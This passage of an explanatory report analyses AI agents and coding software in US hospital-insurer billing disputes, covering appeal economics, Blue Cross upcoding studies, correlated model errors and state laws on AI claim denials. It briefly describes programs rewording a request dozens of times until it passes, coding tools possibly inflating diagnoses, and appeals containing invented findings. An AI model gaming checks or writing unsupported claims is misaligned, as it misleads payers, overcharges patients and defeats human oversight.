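In their report on the book exchange, Anthropic's researchers compared agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. Realtid reports that they suggest similar requirements for AI agents, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Such a test would be useful for appeals, where the agent could tell the patient what it will ask for, what it would accept instead and which records it will share, so that the patient could correct it before it sends anything.

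Anthropic has also considered a signed document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, similar to the written mandate a hospital could give its agent. The colon patient's version might let the agent send her surgical records only to the insurer, and require it to ask her before it withdraws an appeal or accepts a different treatment. It shouldn't include the lowest terms she would accept, because an insurer that read it could offer her exactly those terms.

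## Why cheaper disputes can multiply, and what that costs

Hospitals and insurers now drop many small disputes because pursuing them costs more than they could win. If software can file an appeal or check a claim at a cost of a few dollars, many of those disputes become worth pursuing, even if the software bargains no better than a person.

### When an appeal or a review pays for itself

A hospital that cares only about money appeals when its chance of winning, *p*, times the sum at stake, *S*, exceeds the cost of the appeal, *c*:

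*pS* > *c*.

Suppose an appeal costs a hospital $120 in staff time and the hospital wins 40% of its appeals. Appealing is then worth the cost only if more than $300 is at stake. If software cuts the cost to $6, that threshold falls to $15.

The insurer compares the cost of reviewing a claim with the expected saving, which is the chance of finding a reason to pay less multiplied by the amount it would save. If a nurse's review costs $60 and one review in ten finds such a reason, the insurer should review only claims on which it could save more than $600. If a review costs $3, the threshold falls to $30, and both sides will dispute claims that were previously too small for either to contest.

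More disputes don't necessarily cost more in total. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, of which 100 are worth more than $300, 700 are worth between $15 and $300, and the rest less. Answering an appeal costs the insurer $50 by hand and $4 with software. These numbers are also invented:

| Who automates | Appeals | Hospital's cost | Insurer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 |
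| Hospital only | 800 | $4,800 | $40,000 | $44,800 |
| Both | 800 | $4,800 | $3,200 | $8,000 |

When both sides automate, the number of appeals rises from 100 to 800, but their total cost falls by more than half. This saving depends on the programs settling nearly all of the appeals without a doctor. If more than 60 of the 800 also need a doctor's time, at $150 each, the total exceeds the original $17,000.

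### Why both sides may automate and end up worse off

Now suppose that the software costs each side $2 million a year. A side that automates alone wins an extra $5 million a year from the other, but if both automate, these gains cancel out. The table gives the change in each side's yearly income, in millions of dollars:

| | Insurer holds back | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital holds back | Hospital 0, insurer 0 | Hospital −5, insurer +3 |
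| Hospital automates | Hospital +3, insurer −5 | Hospital −2, insurer −2 |

The hospital does better by automating, whether or not the insurer does. It gains $3 million instead of nothing if the insurer doesn't automate, and loses $2 million instead of $5 million if the insurer does. The insurer is in the same position, so both automate, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

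The dilemma disappears if the software saves enough work on clear cases. If it also saves each side $3 million in staff time, each side ends up $1 million ahead when both automate. Ensemble's fully automated radiology requests may be an example of such savings.

Cheaper appeals can also make bad denials unprofitable. Suppose an insurer cuts $200 from each claim in a group and would lose 60% of the appeals. If an appeal costs $150, the hospital won't file, because it would win only $120 on average, and the insurer keeps the $200. If an appeal costs $10, the hospital files every time and the insurer keeps only $80 on average. If the insurer spends more than $80 per claim on reviews and replies, it does better to pay the claims in full.

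Companies on both sides expect AI to save them money. CNA reported that UnitedHealth Group expects to save nearly $1 billion in 2026 and HCA about $400 million. Both can be right if the savings come from less paperwork. But if they come from paying hospitals less or collecting more from insurers, the other side loses that money. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke, told CNA that "no one's going to win" a contest of bot against bot.

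The table leaves out patients and employers. An appeal that gets a patient an operation she needs may be worth its cost even if the hospital and insurer both lose money on it. But patients and employers also pay for the software on both sides, through premiums and hospital prices.

### What the first Blue Cross study measured

The same arithmetic applies to billing codes. Software can search every record for another diagnosis that would raise the payment, while a human coder has limited time to look. If hospitals respond to this incentive, the average severity their codes report, known as coding intensity, should rise.

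The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, has published two studies that attribute such a rise to AI. The first was carried out by Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that the association partly owns (BenefitsPRO, 2026), so the researchers work for the insurers' side.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined hospital stays of privately insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. It counted only types of stay that hospitals can code at different levels of severity, and called a stay complex if its code included a complication or another serious condition. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals where it increased most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others.

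This comparison exaggerates how unusual the first group was, because the researchers picked those hospitals for their growth. The group also started below the others, so some of its hospitals may have been catching up after years of leaving diagnoses out. But catching up alone doesn't explain why the group finished above the others.

The researchers then looked at anemia from blood loss after childbirth. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which insurers can see in their claims. The table compares hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis grew by more than 30% with the rest:

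| | Fast-growing hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the anemia code, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Stays with the anemia code, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Stays with a transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Stays with a transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusion rates as flat, but the rate rose by half at the hospitals where anemia coding grew fast. Transfusions at those hospitals fell from about 20 per 100 anemia codes to about 10, compared with 13 at other hospitals. They may have coded only the worst cases at first and later coded milder cases than other hospitals do. If the other hospitals' coding rate of 8.2% is about right, catching up to it accounts for roughly half of the increase in coding.

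The most direct evidence of wrong codes is an audit by one Blue Cross insurer. A hospital system in its market had raised its use of the anemia code from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. The insurer checked a sample of records with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The study doesn't give the number of records, and the insurer chose an extreme case, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals.

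### Whether AI caused the increase

Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing, because surveys and press releases show hospitals adopting AI scribes and coding tools during the period. They didn't measure which hospitals used AI.

Their quarterly figures weaken this argument. At the fast-growing hospitals, the complex share rose by 3.5 percentage points between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, a period the researchers treat as before significant AI adoption. That is about 1.2 points a quarter, the same pace as over the following two years. If AI had caused most of the increase, the pace should have increased as more hospitals adopted it. The study cites earlier research that found coding intensity rising from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, when hospitals relied on human coders.

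To estimate the cost, the researchers compared what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays hadn't changed. In the invented colon operation example, the insurer pays $13,600 for an operation without a complication and $20,000 for one with a complication. If the number with a complication rises from 47 to 60 out of 100, the insurer pays 13 × $6,400, or $83,200, more. The method removes the effect of higher prices but counts the whole $83,200 as coding intensity, even if some of the 13 additional patients really were sicker.

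Using this approach, Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth (1.8 percentage points) of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to coding. They put the cost of the anemia code in maternity stays at $22 million. In *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, the association puts the possible effect of AI-enabled coding at about $663 million for inpatient care and $1.67 billion or more for outpatient care. These much larger figures are national projections, according to Becker's *BCBS study*. Wennberg and colleagues' method covers inpatient stays, so it doesn't support the larger outpatient figure.

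### The second study, and the hospitals' reply

The association's second study, published in September 2026, found that the share of stays billed as complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices by Nearly $1 Billion*. The association estimates the extra cost to Blue Cross insurers at $942 million. That figure shouldn't be added to the $663 million from the first study, because the two periods overlap.

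About $653 million of the total came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that these diagnoses moved more than 55,000 cases into costlier groups, adding about $11,800 to each. A patient who owes 20% of her bill would pay about $2,360 more for such a stay, unless she had reached her plan's yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs.

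The second study used more measures of care. At the hospitals where coding grew fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, but patients' use of intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and days in the hospital was similar or lower. This is better evidence than transfusions alone, because sicker patients would probably need more of at least one of these. It doesn't show that AI was the cause, since hiring more coders could produce the same pattern.

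*Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's claim that some secondary diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for AI to find. Such a diagnosis may be correct and still require little treatment. Razia Hashmi, an executive at the association, allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more for similar care*).

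Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), whose members include hospital finance staff, objects to using transfusions as the test for anemia after childbirth, because doctors treat many cases with iron or observation (HFMA, *Payer study*, 2026). He is right that a missing transfusion doesn't disprove the diagnosis, but that doesn't explain why fewer than one in five cases in the audit met clinical criteria. The companies that sell billing tools argue that they are correcting years of incomplete records (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026).

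The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, and that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, so it rises when hospitals use codes that pay more, even if patients are no sicker. Aging also can't explain why anemia codes tripled among women giving birth at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

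The hospital association also accuses insurers of upcoding. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, and the association cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those insurers. Insurers evidently respond to the same incentive as hospitals, but their conduct doesn't make the hospitals' codes correct.

### AI scribes and doctors' visits

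Trilliant Health, which advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, studied six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. It used claims from 2018 to 2024 from many insurers. According to HFMA, visits at all six shifted towards codes for more demanding consultations, though by different amounts.

The study is more independent than the insurers' research, but it also doesn't establish why the codes rose. The scribes could have recorded work that doctors used to leave out, the notes could have overstated the work, or something else could have changed. The hospital association points out that the coding guidelines for such visits changed too. A comparison with similar health systems that had no scribes would help separate these causes.

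Trilliant considers fraud unlikely, because it would require doctors or software companies at unrelated health systems to conspire. But wrong codes can spread even if everyone involved is honest. If six health systems use similar software that treats every low blood count as anemia, all six will bill for anemia too often.

Wennberg and colleagues quote one scribe company's claim that its product brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician each year, but that money could come from accurate notes, exaggerated ones or a mixture. Anirban Gangopadhyay, co-founder of the small insurer Angle Health, told Becker's that his team hadn't seen flagrant fraud, usually just coding problems that providers fix when asked (*Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*).

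Researchers could get a better answer by recording when each hospital switched on its coding tool and comparing its codes with those of hospitals that adopted the same tool later. Doctors would also need to review a random sample of records from before and after the change, without knowing which were which.

### Whether denials and disputes are increasing

The evidence on denials is thinner than the evidence on coding. Dennis Laraway, finance chief of Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's that insurers initially deny more than 15% of the hospital's claims, but that the rate falls below 2% after appeals. Out of 1,000 claims, insurers would deny more than 150 and later pay more than 130 of those. Laraway considers the effort this takes unsustainable for both sides.

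His figures come from one hospital system at one time, so they don't show whether denials are rising or whether AI is responsible. Some of the first denials may have been correct, if the hospital hadn't yet sent a required document. Measuring a trend would require an insurer to publish its first denials, appeals and final payments for the same kinds of claims over several years.

Disputes have clearly multiplied in the arbitration of out-of-network bills. Doctors, hospitals and insurers started 16% more cases in the second half of 2025 than in the first. Jones (2026), in *The Price Tag for the No Surprises Act*, a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association presentation, gives these costs for 2025:

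| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Government fees | $80 million |
| Arbitration firms' fees | $1.3 billion |
| Awards above the insurers' benchmark rates | $12.6 billion |

The nearly $1.4 billion in fees is the cost of deciding the disputes. The $12.6 billion is mostly a transfer from insurers to providers, and ghost rates may have inflated it by lowering the benchmark. Jones projects a total of $291 billion through 2030, assuming cases keep growing at their present rate. If costs stayed at the 2025 level, the six-year total would be about $84 billion.

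Software probably helps companies file so many cases, but providers win so often, and are awarded so much, that filing would often be profitable even if people did all the work. In *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates*, Gale (2025) reports that Elevance's finance chief has accused some providers of misusing the process. The recent cut in the government's fee tests this incentive, because it should lead to more disputes over small bills.

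### When many programs make the same mistake

If 100 hospitals make unrelated coding mistakes, an insurer that pays all of them will overpay on some claims and underpay on others, and much of the error will cancel out. The errors won't cancel out this way if the hospitals' programs tend to make the same mistakes.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out the mathematics. Suppose there are *N* programs and the errors of each have a variance of σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. The average correlation between two programs' errors is ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move together perfectly. The variance of the average error is then

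(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding programs shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With σ² = 1 and 100 programs, the variance is 0.01 if the errors are unrelated. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505, and even a million programs would not bring it below 0.5.

Ross and colleagues tested this idea on financial trading. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Adding more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model, so the 0.5 in the example is close to the ratio they measured.

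The remaining part of a trade isn't always a mistake, because capable models may respond sensibly to the same news. In simulated markets, the models' agreement kept the price closer to the true value as more of them traded, as long as their information was accurate. The researchers then gave every model commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times the baseline.

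All these experiments concern financial markets. Medical billing appears only in an appendix, as an untested application, and the researchers leave open whether the results hold in other fields.

If billing programs do share errors, one harm could be that some mistakes are never disputed. Suppose the hospital's program and the insurer's program each misread 10% of records. Both misread the same record 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 5.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. The programs may then agree on the wrong answer, and neither side has a reason to ask a person to check. To catch such errors, the hospital and insurer need to send some undisputed cases to a doctor as well.

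### A simulation of tighter rules

When an insurer or a hospital manager blocks one way of gaining money, people may turn to another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated hospital, Medi-Sim, to study this. An administrator sets rules such as bonuses and capacity, and care teams respond by changing how they code, which patients they accept or delay, how much effort they make and how they use scarce resources.

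When the researchers increased audits, upcoding fell, but the teams' preference for easy patients more than doubled. A team that can no longer exaggerate how sick its patients are has more reason to avoid patients whose care costs more than it earns. An insurer that checked only the codes would think the audits had worked, because it would not see the teams' stronger preference for easy patients.

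Wang and colleagues then used a language model to write and revise sets of rules, and tested each set in the simulator. The best set for a mixed goal eliminated upcoding and halved the number of rejected patients, while keeping most of the money a profit-seeking hospital would have made. Rules optimized only for profit increased upcoding.

A real insurer shouldn't expect the same success. The care teams followed fixed formulas, so they couldn't look for new loopholes as language models could. The search could also adjust parts of those formulas, including how strongly coders responded to possible penalties and ethical pressure. An insurer can change its payment rules, but it can't directly set how a hospital's coders respond. The finding about audits is more useful because it came from a separate test that didn't change the teams' formulas, though the size of the effect still depends on the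 simulator.

### Making disputes less frequent

Hospitals and insurers could prevent some disputes by agreeing on criteria before treatment. If a contract defined sepsis, both sides could predict the result of a case like the colon patient's, and an appeal with a 5% chance of success would seldom be worth filing. Wennberg and colleagues want payment for severe codes to depend more clearly on objective signs and treatment. But if insurers paid for anemia only after a transfusion, for example, hospitals would have a reason to give transfusions that patients don't need. Requiring a blood count, repeated to rule out a faulty reading, would be safer, and a doctor could still explain an exception.

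Immediate decisions help with requests that clearly meet the criteria, and they let the hospital learn about a missing document before the insurer denies the request. But with instant answers, a program could also reword the same request 50 times until one version passes. The insurer could refuse to reconsider a request without new facts and have a person examine any request whose description of the patient keeps changing.

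Random audits would measure errors in cases that nobody disputes. An insurer that audits only suspicious claims can't tell how common errors are among the rest, but a random sample would let it estimate the error rate across all claims. If the sample shows that a hospital codes accurately, the insurer could stop reviewing most of that hospital's claims, which would save both sides money.

Some audits should still concentrate on likely offenders, but those may not be the organisations with the highest rates of serious diagnoses. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two insurers that report their members' diagnoses to Medicare. One reports a disease in 10% of its members when the true rate is 5%. The other reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. The first insurer exaggerates more, even though its reported rate is lower.

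Because auditors don't know the true rates, Chang and colleagues estimate what each insurer would have reported about the other insurers' members, and use the differences to rank how willing each is to exaggerate. In simulated data, this ranking found the worst offenders with fewer audits than other methods. The method works only if the data include every difference in health that affects the diagnoses. Otherwise, an insurer with unusually sick patients could look dishonest.

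Audits deter deliberate upcoding only if being caught costs more than repaying the money. Suppose a hospital gains $6,400 by adding a false complication to a colon operation, and the insurer audits 5% of claims. If the hospital merely repays what auditors find, it still gains an average of $6,080 per false claim. Removing that profit would take a penalty of $121,600 on top of repayment. If the insurer audited 20% of claims, a penalty of $25,600 would be enough.

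Penalties that large would be unfair for an honest mistake, and hospitals that feared them might leave out real diagnoses or avoid sick patients. It would be better to reserve such penalties for false records or persistent errors, and to handle single mistakes by repayment.

For appeals, a charge that only the loser pays works better than a fee for every filing. Suppose preparing an appeal costs the hospital $6 and the charge is $50:

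| Appeal | Average winnings | Cost with a $50 filing fee | Average cost if only the loser pays $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 at stake, 90% chance of winning | $54 | $56 | $11 |
| $200 at stake, 10% chance of winning | $20 | $56 | $51 |

The filing fee stops both appeals, including the one that would probably succeed, while the loser's charge stops only the weak one. Patients should be exempt from the loser's charge, because someone with a 40% chance of getting a needed operation approved shouldn't have to risk a penalty to appeal.

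Insurers should also pay a charge when an independent reviewer overturns a denial. If an insurer instead paid $50 every time it reversed its own decision, it could save money by rejecting more appeals. The reviewer should also examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. Otherwise, an insurer could keep its penalties low by refusing care to the patients least likely to complain.

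## Laws on who may decide, and what they leave out

State lawmakers have mostly regulated who may refuse care, rather than how often refusals are wrong. These laws usually let an insurer's software approve a request by itself, but require a doctor or other qualified clinician to make or review any refusal on medical grounds. This protects patients from the more harmful mistake, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. It does much less for disputes over codes and prices, where the patient's need for care isn't in question.

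### Six state laws

California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, covers health plans, health insurers and the contractors that review care for them, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. It bars any AI, "algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the ban covers all software, an insurer can't avoid it by using software with fixed rules instead of a language model.

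Because the act covers decisions to "modify" a request, only a clinician may cut a doctor's request for 18 therapy sessions to 12. Software could probably approve 12 immediately and leave the other six open while the insurer waits for records. The act doesn't define "delay", though, so it is unclear whether software delays care when it sends a complete request to a slow queue.

Five other states have passed laws with the same aim but different wording:

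| State | In force | Rule on refusals | Disclosure and audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity | Policies open to the public on request; state may inspect the tool | Fine for each failure; a health plan's willful violation is a crime |
| Maryland | October 1, 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | Policies filed with the state; quarterly review; state may inspect the tool | Fines, restitution, loss of license, misdemeanor charges |
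| Nebraska | January 1, 2026 | AI may not be the "sole basis" of a medical refusal | Notice to the state, providers, members and the public; state may audit | None in the act |
| Texas | Plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 | Automated systems may not make a medical refusal "wholly or partly" | State may audit at any time | None in the act |
| Arizona | July 1, 2026 | Medical director must individually review each medical refusal | None | None in the act |
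| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | A clinician must make every medical refusal of authorization | Yearly certification; written disclosure in policies | Up to $5,000 for repeat violations; loss of license |

Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* gives California's starting date, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025) gives Maryland's. The California Legislature (2025) is the source for the criminal penalty. According to their texts, all six laws were in force in December 2026. A Texas plan that last renewed in late December 2025 stays under the old rules until its next renewal.

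Maryland's law has the widest reach. It covers dental plans and the companies that manage drug coverage for insurers. Its ban, which Counsel Stack reproduces, isn't limited to decisions about medical necessity, so it might also stop software from refusing care over a missing document. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) covers only prior authorization, not an insurer's handling of claims after treatment.

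The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) never mentions AI. An earlier version would have banned AI from denying claims on medical grounds, but the final act instead puts a duty on the insurer's medical director. The Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the bill, still presents it as protection against AI in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026). One advantage of the final wording is that the medical director may not simply adopt anyone's recommendation, whether it came from a program, a nurse or an outside contractor.

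### How much a clinician has to do

Suppose an insurer's software recommends denying coverage for a colon operation, and a doctor reads the software's summary for four minutes and signs the denial. Whether she has complied with the law depends on the state.

In Nebraska, a refusal can be based partly, but not solely, on the software's recommendation. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) separately allows only a physician to deny authorization, or a clinician in a similar field if the person requesting it isn't a physician. Arizona's medical director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely "solely" on recommendations. A doctor who has read a summary and agrees with it could plausibly claim to have met both states' standards.

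The Texas wording looks stricter because it bars an automated system from making a refusal even "partly", but it is unclear whether the system may recommend one. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would also have barred software from suggesting a refusal or assisting in one, but legislators took those words out of the ban. An insurer can therefore argue that they chose to allow recommendations. A patient can answer that a system partly makes a decision if the doctor follows its recommendation, and that the final act still defines automated systems as ones that "make, suggest, or recommend" decisions. A court or regulator would have to settle which reading is right.

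California's law comes closest to describing what a review involves. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files. That practice would not meet California's standard, and Arizona's requirement of individual review should also rule it out. Neither law sets a minimum time per file or limits how many files a doctor gets in a day, so a heavy workload could still discourage doctors from overruling the software.

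In California, a refusal must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The colon patient's surgeon would then know whom to call about the missing antibiotics. An auditor could also look up the name in the insurer's computer logs to see whether that person had opened the record.

Nebraska bars insurers from paying review companies according to how many requests they deny, and from rewarding or punishing reviewers for the number of denials they issue or uphold. This may leave out other pressures to deny care. For example, naviHealth reportedly set its staff a target for the length of nursing stays, which the company could argue wasn't based on the number of denials.

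The laws also restrict the data behind a decision. In California and Maryland, software may not base a decision "solely" on a group dataset, meaning data about other patients. nH Predict could meet this rule if it also used the patient's own record. In Alabama, insurers must certify that their AI does not rely on a group dataset at all. Read literally, this requirement would exclude nearly every predictive model, because these models learn from past patients' data.

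But an Alabama insurer can satisfy the requirement by signing an attestation based on "reasonable reliance" on its own policies and its vendors, so an executive who trusts a vendor's description of the software may be able to sign even if no one has tested it. The insurer can use the same attestation for the rule that a clinician must make each refusal.

### Plans outside the states' reach

None of these laws would help the colon patient if her employer pays for its workers' care directly, as happens in most workers' plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, exempts such self-funded plans from most state insurance laws if the employer is private. According to KFF, ERISA would probably also override state rules on using AI to review claims.

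ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software does the review. Its rules require a plan to consult a health professional on an appeal that depends on medical judgment, so a patient may have to appeal before she has a right to a clinician's opinion. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review authorization denials that involve clinical issues, but the pledge is voluntary.

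An employer could get the same protection by writing it into its contract with the company that runs its plan. Connecticut has done something similar for its own workers. On September 16, 2026, state comptroller Sean Scanlon announced rules for state health plans with more than 270,000 members (WSHU, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*, 2026). A person must review every adverse healthcare decision, and insurers must disclose their audit procedures to the comptroller. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that Scanlon wants legislators to pass similar rules for all the plans that Connecticut regulates.

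Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage and override most state law. KFF reports that under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, an insurer may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that doesn't account for the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must also review each denial based on medical necessity. If a program predicts that a patient will need 20 days in a nursing facility, the insurer can use the prediction but can't stop paying on day 20 solely because of it. The insurer must also consider the patient's condition, such as whether the patient can walk yet.

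Like Nebraska's and Arizona's laws, the rules don't specify how much weight a reviewer may give the prediction. In 2024 the government also proposed rules against bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

Private insurers manage care for many members of Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. A regulation requires these insurers to have "an individual" with suitable expertise make each denial, but it doesn't mention AI. States can use their contracts with the insurers to add requirements, such as disclosing the use of AI in prior authorization.

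### What insurance commissioners can ask

In 2023 the NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI that states can issue to their insurers. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026, according to KFF. The bulletin covers every type of insurance and every stage from product design to claims. It reminds insurers that existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, apply to decisions they make with AI.

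Insurers should have written policies on their use of AI and controls to reduce harm to customers. Regulators may ask how a company tests its systems and what results they produce, even if it bought them from a vendor. Otherwise, an insurer might reply that only the vendor knows how the software works. The NAIC has also drafted an evaluation tool, a set of questions that examiners can use to learn how much AI an insurer uses, how it supervises that AI, and what data its riskiest models need.

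Neither document bans automated refusals. They help a regulator collect figures, such as how often an insurer's doctors overrule the software, but the regulator still has to interpret those figures.

### Four disputes under these laws

The laws treat disputes very differently depending on what the insurer refuses and why:

| Dispute | Human review on the payer's side | Human review on the provider's or patient's side |
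|---|---|---|
| The payer refuses the colon operation as unnecessary | Required by all six state laws and in Medicare Advantage | Not required by these laws |
| The payer downcodes the sepsis claim | Generally not required, except in Connecticut's state plans | Not required by these laws |
| Two agents settle the anesthesiologist's bill | Not required by the six state laws | Not required by these laws |
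| One program writes an appeal and another answers it | Usually required if the payer refuses, but not if it agrees | Not required by these laws |

Lawmakers had in mind cases where an insurer refuses to cover an operation. But most of the laws don't apply if software rejects the request because the member number doesn't match, since nobody has judged medical necessity. KFF's figures for HealthCare.gov plans suggest that refusals on non-medical grounds are far more common than medical ones.

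When the insurer downcoded the claim and paid $20,000 instead of $38,400, it accepted that the patient needed her operation and her night in intensive care. It disputed only whether she had sepsis. Texas's act defines an adverse determination as a finding that care was unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and it also leaves insurers free to use AI to detect fraud. Arizona and Nebraska tie their rules to medical necessity too, and Alabama's rules don't cover claims filed after treatment. A hospital in Maryland could argue that downcoding "modifies" health care services, but the insurer would reply that it changed only the payment.

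Whether a clinician sees the file may therefore depend on which argument the insurer makes. If the insurer says that the patient didn't need intensive care, it has raised medical necessity, and California's law applies even though the treatment is over. Arguing that the record doesn't support the code for sepsis probably doesn't raise medical necessity. Yet both arguments depend on the same laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and a doctor is better placed than a clerk to judge either.

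Connecticut's rules close this gap for state plans. Scanlon said insurers can't use AI as the sole basis for downcoding claims, reducing payments to providers or changing billing codes "without a human review". His statement doesn't require the reviewer to be a clinician, so a billing clerk's review might be enough in a dispute over sepsis.

Suppose the anesthesiologist's agent accepts $1,050 from the insurer's program. Neither has denied care, and the law on electronic contracts allows software to make a binding deal that no person has seen. Insurers that now have a person intervene in such negotiations could stop. Connecticut's rule on reducing payments might apply if the insurer's program had cut the bill by itself, but it is less clear that the rule would cover a lower price the doctor's own agent had accepted.

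The anesthesiologist needs someone with authority over his practice's money to check the price. A clinician's review wouldn't help much here, because the doctors don't disagree about the patient. A law for such deals could require each side to name someone with this financial authority and let either side cancel within a few days, before thousands of similar bills settle at the same price.

If the hospital's program writes an appeal and the insurer's program grants it, no person has to read anything. This is convenient when the appeal is accurate, but if it contains an invented finding, the insurer pays because of a false statement that no clinician has checked.

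Nebraska has the clearest rule on refusing an appeal. A physician who took no part in the original refusal and has no financial interest in the result must first consider the relevant records and any medical literature the provider sent. California's ban on refusals by software should also apply to appeals about medical necessity. Arizona's act requires review before a denial but doesn't mention appeals, so it is less certain to cover them.

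An insurer's program could also keep asking for more records instead of refusing. Texas's ban covers adverse determinations but not delays. California and Maryland prohibit software from delaying care, but an insurer can say it needs the records to decide. California limits this excuse by allowing insurers to request only reasonably necessary information.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in health insurance, but not private insurers' handling of claims. The list does include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits such as healthcare, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits, so some software for public health coverage may count as high-risk.

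### When the hospital's software makes the false statement

The six state laws regulate insurers and the companies that work for them. A hospital that lets software choose its billing codes is subject to an older law, the federal False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, including Medicare and Medicaid payments. A hospital can act "knowingly" without intending fraud if it deliberately avoids learning the truth or recklessly disregards it. It may then owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

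If the colon patient had been in traditional Medicare and the hospital had overbilled by $18,400 for sepsis she never had, triple damages would come to $55,200 before the penalty. But the government would have to prove that the code was false and that the hospital had the necessary knowledge. That would be hard with sepsis, because a code that fails one definition may still be defensible under another.

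When a hospital uses an AI coding assistant, attention shifts from what a coder believed to how the hospital supervised the software. A hospital that regularly checks a sample of codes and repays any overpayments it finds has a good defense for an isolated mistake. If an audit rejected most of its anemia codes, as in the Blue Cross example, and the hospital kept using the same program to bill Medicare, the errors would be much harder to call innocent. The act also applies to a company that causes someone else's false claim, so a vendor that designed its product to add unsupported diagnoses could be liable.

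The False Claims Act doesn't normally protect a private insurer that pays with its own money, so the insurer would have to rely on its contract with the hospital and on state fraud law. In Nebraska, an insurer that has approved a treatment must generally pay for it unless the provider knowingly misrepresented the patient's history or care with intent to deceive. The insurer may therefore have to pay for mistakes it could have caught earlier.

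If a program adds a false sentence about an earlier examination to an authorization request and the doctor signs without noticing, Nebraska's exception probably wouldn't apply, because the doctor didn't intend to deceive anyone. Requiring intent protects patients and doctors from insurers that approve care and then look for a reason not to pay, but it also leaves insurers to pay for unnoticed errors by the doctor's software.

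Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925, introduced in 2025, would require insurers, hospitals and clinicians to disclose their use of AI and leave the final decision to a person. These rules would affect hospital billing most if they covered billing codes and appeal letters as well as treatment. Someone who must approve a letter could still sign it without reading it, so a hospital would also need to show that a person had checked the letter's statements about the patient against her medical record.

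### Whether mandatory review is worth the cost

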